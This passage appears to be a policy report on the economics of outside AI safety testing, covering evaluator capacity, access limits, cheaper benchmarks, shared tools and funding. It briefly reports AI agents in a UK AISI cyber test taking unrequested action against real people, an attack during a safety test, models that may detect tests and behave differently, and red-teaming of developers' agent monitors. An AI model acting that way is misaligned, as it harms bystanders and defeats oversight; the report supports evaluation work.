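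Large customers can demand evidence of testing and take their business elsewhere if they don't get it. According to The New Republic, two business customers account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, which should give them considerable influence. But customers mainly have reason to ask about harm to themselves. In Guerreiro and colleagues' main model, buyers deciding whether to buy an AI system consider the harm it may do to them but not the harm it does to others. A hospital, for example, will want to know how often a model gets drug doses wrong, but it has much less reason to pay for a test of whether the model could help a stranger make a toxin.

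## Why few models are tested in depth

Outside evaluators still test only a small part of what AI companies release. They include the British and American government institutes that test frontier models, and private organizations such as METR and Apollo Research. The British institute, UK AISI, has tested over 30 models since November 2023, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart, CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by its parent agency, NIST.

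### What the counts leave out

The two totals probably cover far fewer than 70 different models. CAISI counts evaluations, so a model that it tests before and after release may count twice. UK AISI counts models, including those it tested only after release. The two institutes have probably tested many of the same models, because both work with a small group of developers.

UK AISI's current pace is hard to work out. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in October 2025 that the institute had tested over 30 models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He gave the same figure six months later, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), perhaps because nobody had updated it. Thirty models in two years is about 15 a year. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether UK AISI had received early access to the newest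 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Narayan replied that the government gives no running commentary on the models it tests, according to Parallel Parliament.

System cards name some of the tests behind these totals, but developers decide what goes into them. Brundage and colleagues found that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable list vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none that CAISI found. CAISI may still have tested one or both companies' models. In June 2026 the US administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, so its work is now even harder to count.

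A count of evaluations also doesn't distinguish brief trials from thorough ones. METR has asked people not to describe its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as audits. It worked under confidentiality agreements, and nobody had formally agreed that its findings would affect the models' release. It also couldn't train GPT-4 further to bring out hidden abilities.

The share of models that outsiders test depends on what counts as a release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examined the safety policies of twelve developers. If each developer released three models a year, each in three versions with different sizes, tools or safeguards (both figures are assumptions), there would be 108 versions a year. The 15 models UK AISI tested would be 14% of that total, even if it tested all 15 before release.

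The real number of versions is higher, because smaller developers release models too and anyone can modify a model whose parameters are public. Miriam Vogel, who heads EqualAI, told Axios that most people use AI through banks, social media platforms, news organisations and other companies that didn't build the model. Each of those companies may add its own instructions and tools, and frontier evaluators will rarely see the result.

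### Staff, time and access

In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write that UK AISI has attracted top technical staff despite paying less than the private sector. They call these staff AISI's most critical asset and warn against giving them too many other jobs. CAISI has less than a third as many staff. Transformer describes CAISI's specialists as some of the best in Washington, but the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer suggests that CAISI might attract more talent if Congress wrote its role into law.

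Evaluators also have to spend staff time on their own security. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. It had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its highest-risk cyber tests while several teams tightened internet controls, set up live monitoring and reconsidered the tests' design. It resumed most of this work only around the beginning of October.

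Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time with models before release, sometimes days instead of weeks. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the developer limits how much they can use it.

These limits can restrict testing more than the price of the runs does, because extra money doesn't help unless the developer raises the limit. At five attempts each, UK AISI's 71 hacking exercises would use up to 17.75 billion tokens, or about $53,000 at the earlier assumed price. At an assumed limit of 2 million tokens a minute, the runs would take about six days. If three evaluators shared that limit equally, each would need more than 18 days, and one with only five days of access could finish about a quarter of the runs.

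Axios quoted no developer in reply to these complaints. OpenAI's later agreements with four outside firms may leave those firms less rushed.

In-depth outside testing depends on the developer's consent. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, testers "have to stay on their good side". UK AISI also relies on voluntary access, since it has no legal power to demand a model. When developers cooperate, the access can be deep. According to NIST, they frequently give CAISI models with reduced safeguards or none.

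The developer's own government can also delay outside testing. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their newest models until US agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that an official said the US wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. OpenAI declined to comment and Anthropic didn't immediately reply, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

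Earlier that month, Anthropic had left UK AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic said only certain US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that UK AISI regained access after 17 days. Narayan then confirmed that it was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he added that a country that relies on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

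### When releases cluster

Suppose an institute has four teams, and each needs three weeks to test a model. (SecureBio took 18 days to test GPT-6.2 Astra for biological risk alone.) If the teams never stop, they can test about 69 models a year:

4 teams × 52 weeks ÷ 3 weeks per model ≈ 69

The institute can test only four models at once. If eight developers each offer a model in the same week and plan to release it three weeks later, the institute has to turn four away or give each model half the time.

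Some models will miss out even if developers don't coordinate their releases. Telephone engineers use a formula, named after the mathematician A. K. Erlang, to work out how often a caller finds every line busy. It also works for models and teams if releases come at random and a model that finds no free team goes out untested:

share untested = (a⁴/4!) ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + a³/3! + a⁴/4!)

Here a is the average number of models that would be under test at once if a team were always free. If each test takes three weeks, a equals the number of releases per year × 3 ÷ 52.

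| Releases a year (assumed) | Share that find no free team | Models untested a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | fewer than 1 |
| 40 | 13% | 5 |
| 60 | 26% | 15 |
| 69 | 31% | 21 |

With 40 releases a year, the four teams would miss about five of them, even though they would have a model to test only half the time. Two more teams would cut the number missed to fewer than one a year, but more than 60% of the time the teams would have no model to test. They could use the gaps to write new tests, so the money wouldn't be wasted, but a funder who looks only at the number of models tested may think the institute has too many staff.

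Cutting each test to one week would also let four teams test almost all of the 40 models. The institute could then report a higher total while examining each model less thoroughly. The table may understate the problem, since real releases probably cluster more than random ones because competitors often respond to each other's launches.

### Choosing which models to test

Evaluators can save the most work by testing only models above some threshold. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, described the models it chooses as "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", Mint reports. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes a more formal US government rule. Under an executive order, security agencies use a classified measure of cyber ability to identify "covered frontier models".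 They then ask participating developers for up to 30 days of access before anyone else outside the company gets the model. If 12 of the 108 versions in the earlier example crossed the threshold, evaluators would avoid 96 evaluations.

A threshold for cyber ability can miss a model that is dangerous only in biology. Whether a model reaches the threshold also depends on how it is tested. Claude Opus 4's GAIA score nearly doubled with a different scaffold, so it would have reached a threshold between the two scores with only one of the scaffolds. GAIA doesn't measure danger, but scores on a cyber test can also depend on the scaffold.

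The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the US standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Outsiders can't check the government's wider testing plans either. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the White House had finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but hadn't published it.

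A threshold could instead use the amount of computing used in training. Developers know this figure before any testing, so the threshold is easy to apply. But as training methods improve, developers can build dangerous models that stay below it.

Evaluators can also save work by testing one member of a model family and assuming that the result applies to the others. This assumption is fairly safe for dangerous abilities if they test the most capable version, because the weaker ones are unlikely to do better. It is much less safe for safeguards. The variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested came from one checkpoint but differed sharply in what they refused, so testing only the safest one would have overstated the safeguards of the others.

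Evaluators can also retest a model only after a change large enough to affect the result. If a developer updates a model monthly and only two of the year's twelve updates are that large, this saves ten evaluations. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want automated monitoring between full assessments, new reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and findings that expire when their assumptions no longer hold.

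It is hard to decide which changes are material, especially if the developer makes that decision. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve safety policies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, and that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear reason. The policies' median score on 65 criteria was 18%. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do better or worse in practice.

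If a model changes after testing, the results may not apply to the released version. In 2023 OpenAI gave several early versions of GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, but not the version it released. OpenAI acknowledged that the final version was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts, both relevant to the dangers being tested. It said a reliable judgment would need further experiments on the final version.

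A model can also become more dangerous without any update. Stelling and colleagues note that better scaffolds or new attack methods can make existing safeguards inadequate. A rule that requires retesting only when the developer changes the model would not cover such cases.

### Would more money or earlier testing help?

Chan thinks short testing windows, limited access and expensive tests all result from testing being voluntary. He is probably right about the first two. UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, according to Transformer, but still didn't get access to Mythos 5.1. His explanation works less well for expensive tests, because a set of unpublished software flaws costs the same however cooperative the developer is.

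Better access alone wouldn't be enough either. Even if developers gave UK AISI unlimited use of all 108 versions in the example, it would test only about 15 in a year at its current rate, leaving about 93 untested. For an already well-funded institute, access to the most capable models is probably the more urgent problem. But to test many more models, it would also need more skilled people, and more money would help only if it could find them.

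Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that outside testing should happen during training, because a misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests. The Hugging Face attack, which happened during a safety test, supports his argument.

Earlier testing needs more staff and deeper access, and both are already scarce. If the institute in the example tested each model at three points during training and again before release, its four teams could cover about 17 models a year instead of 69. The tests before release would still be necessary because the model may change after the last checkpoint and some risks, such as jailbreaks by the public, depend on the finished safeguards. A cheaper option would be to run short automated tests during training and call in a full team only when the results look worrying, though the tests could miss a problem if the model detects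 them and behaves differently.

Testing during training could also cause the harm it is meant to prevent, as UK AISI's own incident shows. Chan thinks earlier tests, tighter isolation and monitoring all help, but that a system much smarter than the people who built its enclosure will remain hard to contain.

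## Cheaper tests, shared tools and reused results

Evaluators who can't hire more staff or get more time with a model can try to do more with what they have by running fewer tasks, using software others have written, or relying on results others have paid for. Researchers developed most of these methods to rank models on general ability, and the methods save less when the goal is to find dangers.

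### Choosing which tasks to run

Many tasks are of little use for telling which model is better, because almost every model solves them or almost none does. Suppose five models, A to E, have each tried eight tasks, with the results below.

| Task | Solved by | Pass rate | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E | 100% | no |
| 2 | A, B, C, D | 80% | no |
| 3 | A, B, C | 60% | yes |
| 4 | A, B, D | 60% | yes |
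| 5 | A, B | 40% | yes |
| 6 | A, C | 40% | yes |
| 7 | E | 20% | no |
| 8 | none | 0% | no |

On the full test, A solves six tasks, B five, C four, D three and E two. If the evaluator keeps only the half of the tasks with pass rates between 30% and 70%, the scores are four, three, two, one and zero, and the ranking is the same.

A common measure of how much a task reveals about a model's ability is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the model solves the task. It peaks at 0.25 when p is 50%. The value is 0.24 for tasks 3 to 6, 0.16 for tasks 2 and 7, and zero for tasks 1 and 8.

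*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes the 30–70% rule and tests it on eight agent benchmarks. On seven, the rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, making the tests about 1.8 to 3.3 times shorter. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* rounds this to between 2 and 3.5 times. The eighth, SciCode, had only four tasks in the middle range, too few for the rule to work. Running one agent on the seven benchmarks with published costs costs about $800 at median prices, and the rule would save about $450 of that if costs fall in proportion to the number of tasks.

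Fixed sets of questions can shrink much further. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) used the past results of hundreds of models to group questions that call for similar abilities and are about equally hard. They kept one question from each group and weighted it by the group's size. With 100 questions instead of about 14,000, they could estimate a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to within about two percentage points on average. They cut a larger collection of tests from 29,000 questions to 180, but on a version of Stanford's HELM they needed 1,000 of about 10,000 questions.

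Another method is to test every model roughly and only the best ones thoroughly. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, designed such a procedure for HELM. The evaluator starts with 20 questions per subject area and estimates the model's rank. If the model clearly ranks low, the evaluator stops, because its exact rank matters little. Otherwise the evaluator moves on to 50 questions, then 200, then 1,000, and finally the full set. On seven new models, this cut computation by a factor of up to 200 and gave ranks close to those from the full test.

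The 200-fold saving applies to models near the bottom of the ranking. A model that might be the best gets the full test, so there is no saving, and frontier developers mostly test models of that kind. Perlitz and colleagues also found that evaluators can safely drop questions but not whole subjects, because a different choice of subjects could easily change the ranking.

Shortening agent tests saves less because they start with only dozens or hundreds of tasks, and each needs a long run. The evaluator also needs full results from at least five to ten agents, and preferably about fifteen, to tell which tasks to keep. With ten models a year and a suite that stays useful for 14 months, as in the earlier example, the suite would be nearly obsolete by the time the evaluator could reliably shorten it.

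When each task involves training a model, the saving is close to zero. In MLE-bench, an OpenAI test, an agent enters 75 machine-learning competitions and gets 24 hours on a graphics processor for each. One pass takes 1,800 processor-hours and costs about $5,500, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. Such tests matter for safety because they help show whether a model could speed up AI research. The article reports that no general method exists for shortening them, though one might still be found. OpenAI did make a version of PaperBench that costs less than half as much, but it doesn't run the agent's code, so it can't show whether the code reproduces a paper's results.

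| Type of test | Reported saving | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions, estimating a score | 10 to 160 times | many earlier models have taken the full test |
| Fixed questions, estimating a rank | up to 200 times | the model is far from the top |
| Agent tasks | 1.8 to 3.3 times | only the ranking matters |
| Tasks that train a model | almost none | |

### What a short test can miss

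In the example with five models, the short test leaves out task 7, which only E solved. The short test preserves the ranking, with E last on both versions. But if task 7 is to break into a network, the short test misses the most important result, which is that E can do something dangerous that the other models can't.

Maia Polo and colleagues expect larger errors for models that fail simple questions but answer complicated ones, a pattern that training for one field could easily produce. They tested 40 models specialised in areas such as programming, biology and finance. A simpler method of selecting questions, based only on which models had answered each one correctly, became noticeably less accurate. Their preferred method remained accurate, but they were still measuring average scores.

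Ndzomga found that the 30–70% rule works mainly because it drops the hardest tasks, which add more noise than information to a ranking. A safety evaluator, however, should keep those tasks, because a new dangerous ability is likely to appear first on a task that every earlier model failed. The evaluator should instead save money on tasks that every recent model solves.

Short tests can miss rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one question in 1,000, an evaluator is almost certain to see at least one with 14,000 questions, but has only a 9.5% chance with 100. If no failure appears, the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.02% for the full test and 3% for the short one. Failures this rare barely change the average score. An error of two percentage points in that score is very good for comparing models, but it is twenty times the failure rate the evaluator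 is looking for.

Short tests are also poor at showing whether a model has reached a fixed level of danger, such as OpenAI's "High" or "Critical". Ndzomga measured how much of the variation in agents' full scores a short test could predict. Even with the best selection method for each benchmark, that share fell from 90% to 54% when the test had to predict the scores of a random fifth of the agents at once. The rankings stayed fairly accurate, but Ndzomga advises against using the method for claims about absolute ability.

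A short test is more useful for deciding which models need a long one. If an evaluator screens 108 model versions for $1,000 each and fully tests 12 of them for $100,000 each (all assumed figures), it spends about $1.3 million, compared with $10.8 million for fully testing every version. Even if a more cautious threshold sent twice as many versions to the full test, the total would be only $2.5 million. But the screening test has to include the rare and difficult tasks, or a model like E will never reach the full test.

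### What shared software saves

Before running any tasks, an evaluator needs software that connects to the model, gives it tools, records each step and calculates the score. UK AISI's Inspect, which METR adopted, is free software that does this. *BenchMarker* (2026), a paper on a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, explains that every Inspect test has three parts: the task, the solver that attempts it, and the scorer that judges the result. In a hacking exercise, the task is the instructions and the simulated network, the solver is the model with its scaffold, and the scorer is a program that checks whether the agent found the secret string. To test another model, the evaluator changes the solver and keeps the task and scorer.

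The documentation for UK AISI's *Inspect* software lists ready-made components for writing prompts, using tools, holding long conversations and having one model grade another. Other groups can add their own components as separate packages. The UK government named start-ups, academics, AI developers and other governments as intended users in *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*. Research projects such as *BenchMarker* and AstaBench also use Inspect.

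Inspect Evals is a companion collection of complete tests that run on the software. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) lists nine categories of tests, including cybersecurity, agents and safeguards. Evaluators can run these tests without rewriting them, but frontier developers can also study them.

Inspect doesn't reduce what an evaluator pays for tokens, and the evaluator still has to supply whatever is specific to its own question. *BenchMarker*, for example, needed its own scorers to look for leaked questions, shortcuts and bad wording. A safety evaluator also needs private tasks, human baselines, a scaffold that brings out the model's full ability, and people to read what the model did.

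Sharing software can still save a lot of money. UK AISI spent two years building the systems it uses to evaluate frontier models. If five evaluators each spent an assumed $1 million building their own software, they would spend $5 million in total, compared with $1.4 million if one built it and the other four each spent $100,000 adapting it.

### Reusing other people's results

An evaluator can skip a test if someone else has published the result in enough detail. Every Eval Ever, a shared collection of results, is meant to make this possible. It launched in February 2026, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the collection's standard record, which covers who ran the test, whether they developed the model, how they accessed it, what settings they used and what the score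 means. An optional second file contains the model's answer to each question. Converters turn the output of Inspect and two other common testing programs into this format.

By May 2026 the collection held more than 200,000 results covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing these results would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting agent tests, repeats and failed attempts. A similar archive, OpenEval, stores more than 8 million individual responses from 64 benchmarks.

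Anyone who reuses a result has to spend something on checking it. Many of the records lack details another evaluator would need. Batzner and colleagues found that 98% of them had no information about which service ran the model, although the same model can behave differently on different services. They also tried to reproduce published HELM results for three models on 14 tests. On one test they couldn't compare the results, because a change in the order of the data had led the software to pick different examples. On another, the published records for one model contained empty answers with a score of zero, while the new run produced real answers.

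*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist who each pay to test many of the same models. If all four repeat a $40,000 sweep, the size of the one behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, they spend $160,000. Suppose instead that one of them runs it and spends $2,000 on publishing full records. Each of the other three reruns a tenth of the tasks for $4,000 and pays someone $2,000 to read the records. The total is then $60,000, a saving of $100,000:

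saving = 3 × ($40,000 − $6,000) − $2,000 = $100,000

The saving depends heavily on how much checking the others do and how many of the results they can use. All the figures in the table except the $40,000 are assumptions.

| What the other three bodies do | Cost to each | Total for all four | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun a tenth and read the records | $6,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| Can use only half of the results, and run the other half themselves | $23,000 | $111,000 | $49,000 |
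| Rerun half and read the records closely | $28,000 | $126,000 | $34,000 |
| Find serious errors and rerun everything | $46,000 | $180,000 | −$20,000 |

According to the article, using each expensive result in two groups would save more than all the methods of shortening tests combined. The article gives no calculation, and its publisher, the EvalEval Coalition, also runs Every Eval Ever. Using each result twice would halve the cost, which is about what Ndzomga's rule saves on agent tests. The claim is more plausible for tests that require training models, where shortening saves almost nothing.

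Repeating a sweep can be useful. Four separate sweeps give four runs of every task, which help show how reliable an agent is. If the four bodies pooled their records, they would still spend $160,000 but would learn much more from it. An auditor may also need its own results because it can't fully trust the developer's.

### Joint testing by governments

Government institutes can split the work of testing a model. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Suppose a cyber test and a biology test each take a team three weeks. Two institutes would need 12 team-weeks if each ran both tests, but only six if each ran one. Splitting the tests this way gives up a second opinion that could expose a mistake.

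Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing to AI developers, announced a more ambitious plan with the American institute (now CAISI). A developer of any size could test its model once with Scale and choose whether to share the results with a network of government institutes in ten countries. Scale argued that governments would otherwise have to build expensive testing facilities. The announcement did not give a price or name any participating developers. The proposed tests covered mathematics, reasoning and coding, so even a successful scheme might not have replaced tests for biological or cyber danger.

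The plan also needed developers to trust Scale and governments to trust each other. In June 2025 Meta bought almost half of Scale, so other developers using the scheme would have been giving their unreleased models to a company partly owned by a competitor. In 2026 the US administration banned CAISI publications and requested a delay in UK AISI's access to new models, which made it hard for one country to rely on another's tests.

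### The risks of common tests

To check someone else's result properly, an evaluator needs the individual questions and answers. If the first evaluator publishes them, though, they can end up in the training data of later models, as happened with SWE-bench. Every Eval Ever's format partly addresses this with a field for a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a question and its correct answer. Two evaluators who hold the same private questions could publish only the fingerprints and scores, and each could confirm that the other had used the same questions. But nobody without the questions could check the results.

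A flaw in a shared test affects everyone who uses it. In the original version of τ-bench's airline test, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks, so anyone who took the scores at face value would have overrated weak agents. Shared software can also hide errors. Batzner and colleagues cite LLaMA 65B, an early open model that scored 63.7 on MMLU with one testing program and 48.8 with another. If everyone had used the same program, nobody would have seen the discrepancy. Evaluators can guard against this by running a sample of tasks on different software, though this reduces the saving.

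The most important safety results are often the hardest to share. Developers give evaluators unreleased models under confidentiality agreements, and a full record of how a model without safeguards answered questions about biological weapons could help an attacker. Institutes could exchange such records privately, but the public would then see only a summary it couldn't check. To be useful, a shared result must also identify the exact version of the model and its safeguards.

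### Who pays for free tools

Inspect is free to its users because the British government pays UK AISI's staff to develop it. Outside contributors also add to it, some supported by small donations. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* explains that a collection of tests is expensive to maintain because new tests appear constantly, many are poorly documented, and judging a test's quality can require an expert in its subject.

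Every Eval Ever relies mainly on the time of researchers at universities and companies, including IBM and Hugging Face. Batzner and colleagues call this kind of infrastructure a public good that no organisation has enough reason to build alone. They reward large contributions with co-authorship, which may appeal to academics but is unlikely to persuade a company to spend a month cleaning up old records.

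If a shared tool cost, say, $1 million a year to maintain and 100 organisations split that equally, each would pay $10,000, far less than it would spend writing its own. But each can use the tool without paying. If the main funder withdrew, the users would have to agree on who should pay instead, and those with urgent tests might go back to maintaining private versions.

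## Who pays for evaluation now

AI developers, governments, donors, and investors in commercial testing firms pay for evaluation. The published amounts are hard to compare because they cover different periods. An annual budget covers one year, while donors may pay out a commitment over several. A start-up spends an investment round until the money runs out or its customers pay enough to replace it. An institute with a steady $10 million a year may therefore be able to do as much as one that has just raised $30 million.

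### CAISI and UK AISI

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the US budget year that ended in September, and in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Federal Budget IQ's *fy26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* quotes a statement from Congress that gives NIST, CAISI's parent agency, at least $55 million for AI work and lets it spend up to $10 million of that through CAISI.

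Transformer puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, counting half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The loan is worth less than a budget increase if CAISI has to repay it. The House Science Committee reports that Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, proposed an amendment on reimbursing loans but withdrew it.

CAISI's budget of $10 million a year comes to $30 million over three years. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so it spent an average of less than $750,000 of that money on each, even if the whole budget went to evaluations. One $1.9 million laboratory trial like the one with 153 novices would take nearly a fifth of its annual budget.

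A House bill, H.R. 9363, would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, but it still had to pass the full House and the Senate. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs about $100 million a year. He proposed that amount in an amendment and then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know how much CAISI would need. Transformer gives another reason, a House rule that barred the committee from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the lawmakers in charge of spending.

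Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Congress that CAISI could use more money. He said the government struggles to recruit people who can test models because they can easily earn more at private companies.

Even if H.R. 9363 becomes law, CAISI may not get $20 million. An authorisation only permits the spending, and Congress has to provide the money in a separate bill each year. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the Senate's fiscal 2027 proposal, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, includes $1.1 billion for NIST but no figure for CAISI. NIST got $1.85 billion in the 2026 agreement, so if the two totals cover the same items, CAISI would be seeking more money while its parent agency's budget was being cut.

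Congress hadn't passed any of its regular spending bills when fiscal 2027 began on 1 October. The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026) describes a stopgap law that keeps military construction at roughly its 2026 level until 11 December. Such laws normally cover other departments too, so CAISI probably still gets about $10 million a year.

A broader House bill on AI would give CAISI $300 million over fiscal 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts more than the usual government limits, Cybersecurity Dive reports. House Republicans hope to pass the bill before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (*Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, 2026). Any bill that hasn't become law by then lapses and has to be reintroduced. The bill would also override state AI laws. Many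 Democrats and safety advocates oppose that, so CAISI could miss out on the $300 million because of a dispute that has little to do with testing.

Transformer estimates that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding. That implies just under $90 million a year if the estimate is based on the $15 million that includes the loan, or just under $60 million if it is based on the $10 million alone. Either amount is several times what H.R. 9363 would provide. UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, so it has more money per employee, which it can spend on computing or building tests. Some of its budget goes to other work, such as maintaining Inspect.

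The European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, gets technical assistance from METR, an organization funded by donations.

### Donations to nonprofits

METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates* (2026). CNBC (2026) compares this with the $13.6 million METR received in contributions in all of 2024. The new figure is more than five times as large, but it is money promised rather than a year's income. If donors pay the $71 million over an assumed three years, METR will get about $24 million a year from it, less than twice its 2024 contributions.

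METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. At an assumed $400,000 per person a year, including computing and office space, 50 people would cost $20 million a year, and the commitments would last about three and a half years. METR plans to spend the money on other work besides testing models before release, including investigating incidents and studying whether AI is speeding up its own development. Its list of posts for 2026 has summaries of two pre-deployment evaluations, of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. It also has four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and two exercises in which METR staff attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents.

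METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. But it has accepted access and free tokens from developers, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. By the earlier estimate, UK AISI's hacking exercises use up to $53,000 of tokens per model. An evaluator that got those tokens free for ten models a year would save up to $530,000, more than FAR.AI's whole grant for tests of manipulation. Providing the tokens costs the developer less than the evaluator saves if the developer has spare computing capacity.

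Donors can also pay for work that helps a developer. At OpenAI's request, two METR employees and a contractor worked on the report about the Hugging Face attack, and METR took no payment. The exercises against the two companies' monitoring systems took three weeks each and found weaknesses that the companies could fix. If METR's donors paid for the staff time, they were subsidising companies with far more money than METR. The donors may still think it worthwhile, because the public also benefits from the fixes.

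Other nonprofits have received much smaller grants. The grants to FAR.AI and Apart Research total $700,000, about 1% of METR's commitments, but each was for a single project, and the two organisations may have other donors.

### What developers pay

Developers probably spend more on evaluation than anyone else, but how much is hard to tell because they use the same staff and computers for other research. A developer with 100 people working on tests and safeguards, at an assumed $500,000 each, would spend $50 million a year, five times CAISI's budget, before paying for any computing.

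The largest published figure comes from Anthropic's agreement with the consulting firm Accenture. On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would evaluate and red-team its models from inside the company. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year each, which is 20 times CAISI's fiscal 2026 budget and twice what Obernolte wants for it.

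The two companies expect to spend this money but may not spend it evenly over time, so the first year could cost far less than $200 million. The two amounts may also overlap, because Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work directly. If Accenture's $1 billion includes costs that Anthropic covers, the total is less than $2 billion. Embedded evaluators also do more than test finished models, and some of the money may go to recruiting and training.

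If Anthropic spent all of its $200 million a year on people, it could pay for 500 at the assumed $400,000 each, more than ten times METR's staff. There may not be 500 experienced evaluators looking for work, in which case a large buyer could push up salaries and draw people away from government institutes and nonprofits, at least until more people learn the job. That would worsen Kratsios's recruiting problem, and part of any increase in CAISI's budget would go to matching the higher salaries.

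Anthropic describes direct payment as a response to the work's urgency and thinks pooled or government money should replace direct payment in the long term.

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with four outside evaluators look much smaller, though their prices aren't public. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives some of the details:

| Evaluator | Work | Size or length |
|---|---|---|
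| Apollo Research | whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | six people for four months |
| Transluce | the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | six weeks, then about eight more planned for early 2027 |
| METR | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour | a second assessment depends on agreeing its scope |
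| Goodfire | what happens inside models during training | researchers embedded at OpenAI |

The work of Apollo's team totals two person-years, or $800,000 at the assumed $400,000 a year. Even if all four agreements together cost ten times as much, they would total $8 million, or 4% of Anthropic's annual average. A short project with limited access naturally costs less than a five-year programme. thezvi argues that the agreements fall well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. OpenAI calls them a first phase and plans longer embedded work, according to ITPro, so the cost may rise.

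Besides cash, OpenAI is giving Apollo and Transluce the tools and computing they need for their tests. Stan Ventures, summarising OpenAI's policy for earlier outside tests, reports that OpenAI compensated assessors with either money or subsidised computing, regardless of what they found. In those earlier tests, outside groups examined GPT-5's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive people, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems, according to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*.

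### Investors in testing firms

Vals AI, a company that tests how well models do the work of particular industries, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026. CNBC reports that it grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year. A staff of 30 would cost $12 million a year at the assumed $400,000 per employee, so the money would last more than three years, or perhaps two if the company keeps growing.

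Investors expect a return, so a testing firm's work ultimately depends on what its customers will pay for. A bank that wants to know which model reads contracts best is an obvious customer for Vals AI, but it has far less reason to buy a test of whether a model could help someone make a virus. The $40 million may therefore fund little testing for the most serious dangers, although the firm's software and staff could be useful for that work if someone else paid.

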